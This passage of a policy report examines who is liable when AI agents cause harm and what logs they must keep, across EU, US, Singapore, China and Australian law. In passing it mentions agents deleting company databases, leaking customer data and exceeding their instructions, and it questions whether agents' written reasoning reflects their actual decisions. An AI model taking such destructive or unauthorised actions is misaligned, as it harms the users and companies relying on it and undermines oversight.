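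A deployer can also become the provider. If a developer has clearly excluded recruitment but a company sets the agent to rank applicants anyway, the company has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and logging. It may not have the technical access to carry them out, since the developer controls the model and perhaps much of the surrounding software.

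Splitting the work among several agents probably would not avoid the rules. Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* reads the draft as treating a group of agents working towards one high-risk decision as a single system. Enzai sells AI governance software, so it benefits from a broad reading, but under a narrower reading the rules would be very easy to escape. If one agent scored applicants and another sorted them by score, neither would need a log, even though together they rejected people.

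The Act leaves another gap for older systems. It generally exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before a cutoff date, unless their design later changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as such a change, because the new model could alter how the agent behaves while its tools, permissions and stated purpose stay the same.

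### The law that already covers the email

If the company were in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would already protect the customer whose data leaked, without waiting for the AI Act. The GDPR applies to personal data whether a person or an AI agent sends the email. The company would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to document what happened.

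Under the GDPR, records are partly a defence, because a company that decides how to use personal data must be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the attack alone did not prove the agency's security measures inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data had to prove they were appropriate. For the email agent, the company would want evidence of why it gave the agent access to every customer's file and what prevented one customer's data from reaching another. Without that evidence, it could lose a case even if its precautions had been reasonable.

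The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective agent can claim compensation from its developer without proving carelessness. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a privacy breach alone. Companies cannot claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS or SaaStr recover the cost of their deleted databases.

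Take an agent that deletes a family's photographs. The rules on evidence would work in this order:

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can ask for the evidence in a form that people can understand.
3. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
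4. The developer can still try to disprove this.

The family would still have to show its loss and, in most cases, that the defect caused it. The court can presume the defect, the cause or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its explanation is likely. That could matter a lot for agents, since the cause of a failure may not be obvious even from a full transcript.

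The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under rules from 1985. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, so someone harmed by a volunteer's agent program might have no claim against the volunteer.

### Withheld, deleted or never written

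The law treats a missing record quite differently depending on whether the company refuses to hand it over, deleted it, or never made one.

| What the company did | EU Product Liability Directive | GDPR | US federal civil courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld an existing log after a court order | The court presumes a defect | The company loses evidence for its own defence | The court can impose penalties |
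| Deleted the log | Depends partly on national rules and on whether another presumption applies | The company still has to demonstrate compliance | Penalties if it should have kept the log for a lawsuit; the harshest require intent |
| Never kept a log | The court presumes a defect if a safety law required one; otherwise the complexity rule may help | The company still has to demonstrate compliance | Usually no penalty under the rule on lost electronic evidence |

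Rule 37(e), the American rule on lost electronic evidence, applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information that it should have preserved for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court may tell a jury to assume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A firm that automatically deletes agent logs after 30 days, with no reason to expect a claim, would usually face no sanction under the rule.

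In the earlier example, a detailed log raised a customer's chance of winning $100,000 from 50% to 90%. Suppose the customer also has a 90% chance if the company refuses to hand over the log. The company then gains nothing by hiding a log it has kept. But if it never kept one, the customer may still have only a 50% chance, so the company could save an expected $40,000 by not keeping a detailed log. A presumption against companies that withhold evidence therefore works much better alongside a duty to keep logs.

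The EU has linked logging to liability, though only for some products. Certain breaches lead a court to presume that a product is defective, and the directive's introductory text gives the lack of legally required logging equipment as an example. Article 12 of the AI Act could require high-risk agents to have such equipment from December 2027. Other agents will still have no logging duty under the Act.

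The time limits for suing and for keeping logs also don't match. Under the directive, a person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and can sometimes sue up to ten years after the product reached the market. A provider that deletes a high-risk system's logs after the six-month minimum could face a claim two years after deleting them. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which might mean longer than six months, but a cautious developer would probably keep the logs long enough to cover a possible claim.

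### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the blame.

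In the email case, the company could not defend itself just by saying that nobody told the agent to send customer B's data. It could try to show that a supplier's faulty add-on had mixed up the records, but it would need a log of what the add-on returned. AB 316 does not require that log, but it makes a good one more useful to a company that was not mainly at fault.

No published court decision appears to have tested AB 316 yet. The closest well-known case is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the conversation and took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including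 interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that judges may not need a new law to reject the same defence.

Contract law in the United States took a similar position long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So if a company's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs, the company can't escape the contract just because no employee saw the order, though it may have other arguments, such as an obvious mistake.

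The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Its reach would depend heavily on the meaning of "unintended". When the agent at PocketOS deleted the database, neither Anthropic nor PocketOS had intended it, but PocketOS had supplied credentials that allowed it. Making the developer pay in every such case would raise the same problem as applying Britain's self-driving car law to agents.

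California's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, relies on older laws. Regulators can sometimes act without a statute on AI agents, but they may then have to argue from scratch about what reasonable care requires.

### Advice for banks, brokers and agent developers

American regulators have mostly offered advice. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned brokers that agents might act without human approval, exceed the user's authority or take actions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor what agents can access, where to put a person in the process, and how to track and restrict agents' actions. This advice touches on all three mechanisms but adds no new rules. Brokers' existing duties to supervise their business and keep records apply whatever technology they use, so FINRA could discipline a firm over an agent without a rule specific to agents.

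The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards many American companies follow voluntarily, asked the public in January 2026 for evidence on the security of agents. The following month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, which creates no duty, on how to identify agents, grant them authority and tie their actions back to a person's approval. If this work produces a common standard, an investigator could more easily follow a delegation chain from one company to the next.

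In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, published 12 draft practices for financial firms that use AI. The first four deal with governance across the organisation, including the role of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The draft therefore places responsibility far above the employee who starts an agent's task.

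One public comment on the draft, Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, criticises the Board for relying on human oversight and on assigning responsibility after harm, even though the Board accepts that people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. In Erik P's reading, none of the 12 practices governs an action at the moment the agent takes it.

Erik P's alternative, first sent to NIST, would combine limits, records and named owners in a single checkpoint with the rule "no credential, no action". The credential lists the actions the agent may take and names the developer, deployer and operator responsible. It also contains a fingerprint of the agent's approved setup, so changing the model or tools invalidates the credential. The checkpoint issues a signed receipt for each action it allows or refuses.

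This seems a reasonable answer to the scale problem, and the receipts for refused actions would supply some of the missing figures on blocked attempts. But Erik P has patent applications on related technology, and the submission includes tests to run but no results. The design also has the same weaknesses as other checkpoints and registers. It could have let the leaked email through, and it can't show whether the named parties are able to supervise anything.

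### Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework that *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry MDDI, calls the first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. It asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignored the guidance might find its precautions harder to defend after an accident.

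In the Singapore Consensus, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on research priorities, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Bengio and colleagues want logs to include tool calls and their results, the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Users should also be able to see what the agent did on their behalf.

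That is far more specific than Article 12, and it would have helped in the email case by showing where the extra paragraph came from. But it assumes that the agent's written reasoning is a reasonable guide to its decisions, which Google's training experiment gives some reason to doubt. When agents from several companies work together, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the logs consistent, though there may be no such party on the open internet.

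China has issued guidance that applies to agents and strongly emphasises logs. A national standards committee tells operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. The country's cybersecurity response centre has recommended a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib attack. Neither document is a statute, but China's Cybersecurity Law is, and it requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the AI Act. Network logs may show that an agent contacted a server but not what it was trying to do there.

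Logs would do little to identify an anonymous operator, but the Chinese identity system that He, Shan and colleagues describe could help. It would also let the authorities trace agents to people who had done nothing wrong, so the legal process for tracing someone matters as much as the technology.

### Australia after the Medicare visit

In Australia, an incident has pushed the government towards new rules. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a quick review of OpenAI's entry into government systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI sent its notice about four weeks after finding the activity, a failure that a deadline of a few days would address.

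Accepting a recommendation to consider something creates no duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government has not set a rule or a start date. The government also kept the review's findings private, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations fit what went wrong, including the days the notice spent in a public inbox.

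The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures. If a law on agents followed that model, a company would have a strong reason to keep evidence of its limits and reviews. The law might also lead companies to produce a great deal of paperwork that helps their legal defence but is of little use to the people supervising the agent.

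Two weeks later, on 24 November, a parliamentary committee published its own report on AI. In Recommendation 22, as Neely summarises it, the committee asks for laws that can hold people or companies accountable when agents perform tasks they would otherwise be responsible for. Such laws would rule out the argument that the agent alone was responsible, much as AB 316 does. The recommendation does not settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay, or what records either should keep. The committee made more than 40 recommendations, and none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

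### Developer, deployer or employee?

The laws differ most on which organisation should answer. The GDPR would usually start with the deployer, the company that used the customer's data. The Product Liability Directive starts with the manufacturer, usually the developer. The AI Act divides the duties but gives the provider more. AB 316 applies to both developers and deployers and leaves a court to divide the blame.

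These differences partly reflect different harms. A deployer controls the access that makes a leak possible, but a developer has more control over whether an agent misreads an instruction and deletes files on a home computer. Cases are harder when both contribute, such as when a model does more than it was asked to and the deployer's broad permissions allow it.

Contracts can undo much of what lawmakers intend. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That would often favour deployers, but could count against one that gave an agent administrative access for convenience.

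These laws mention individual employees less often, and most make the firm pay. Under the AI Act, an overseer must have the authority to stop the system but faces no fine for failing to use it. Britain's regime for bank managers lets a regulator penalise the individual. AB 316 can also apply to individuals, because a hobbyist who runs an agent at home "uses" AI. However, a victim would first have to find the hobbyist, and the law does not require the hobbyist to keep a log, carry insurance or attach a name to the agent.
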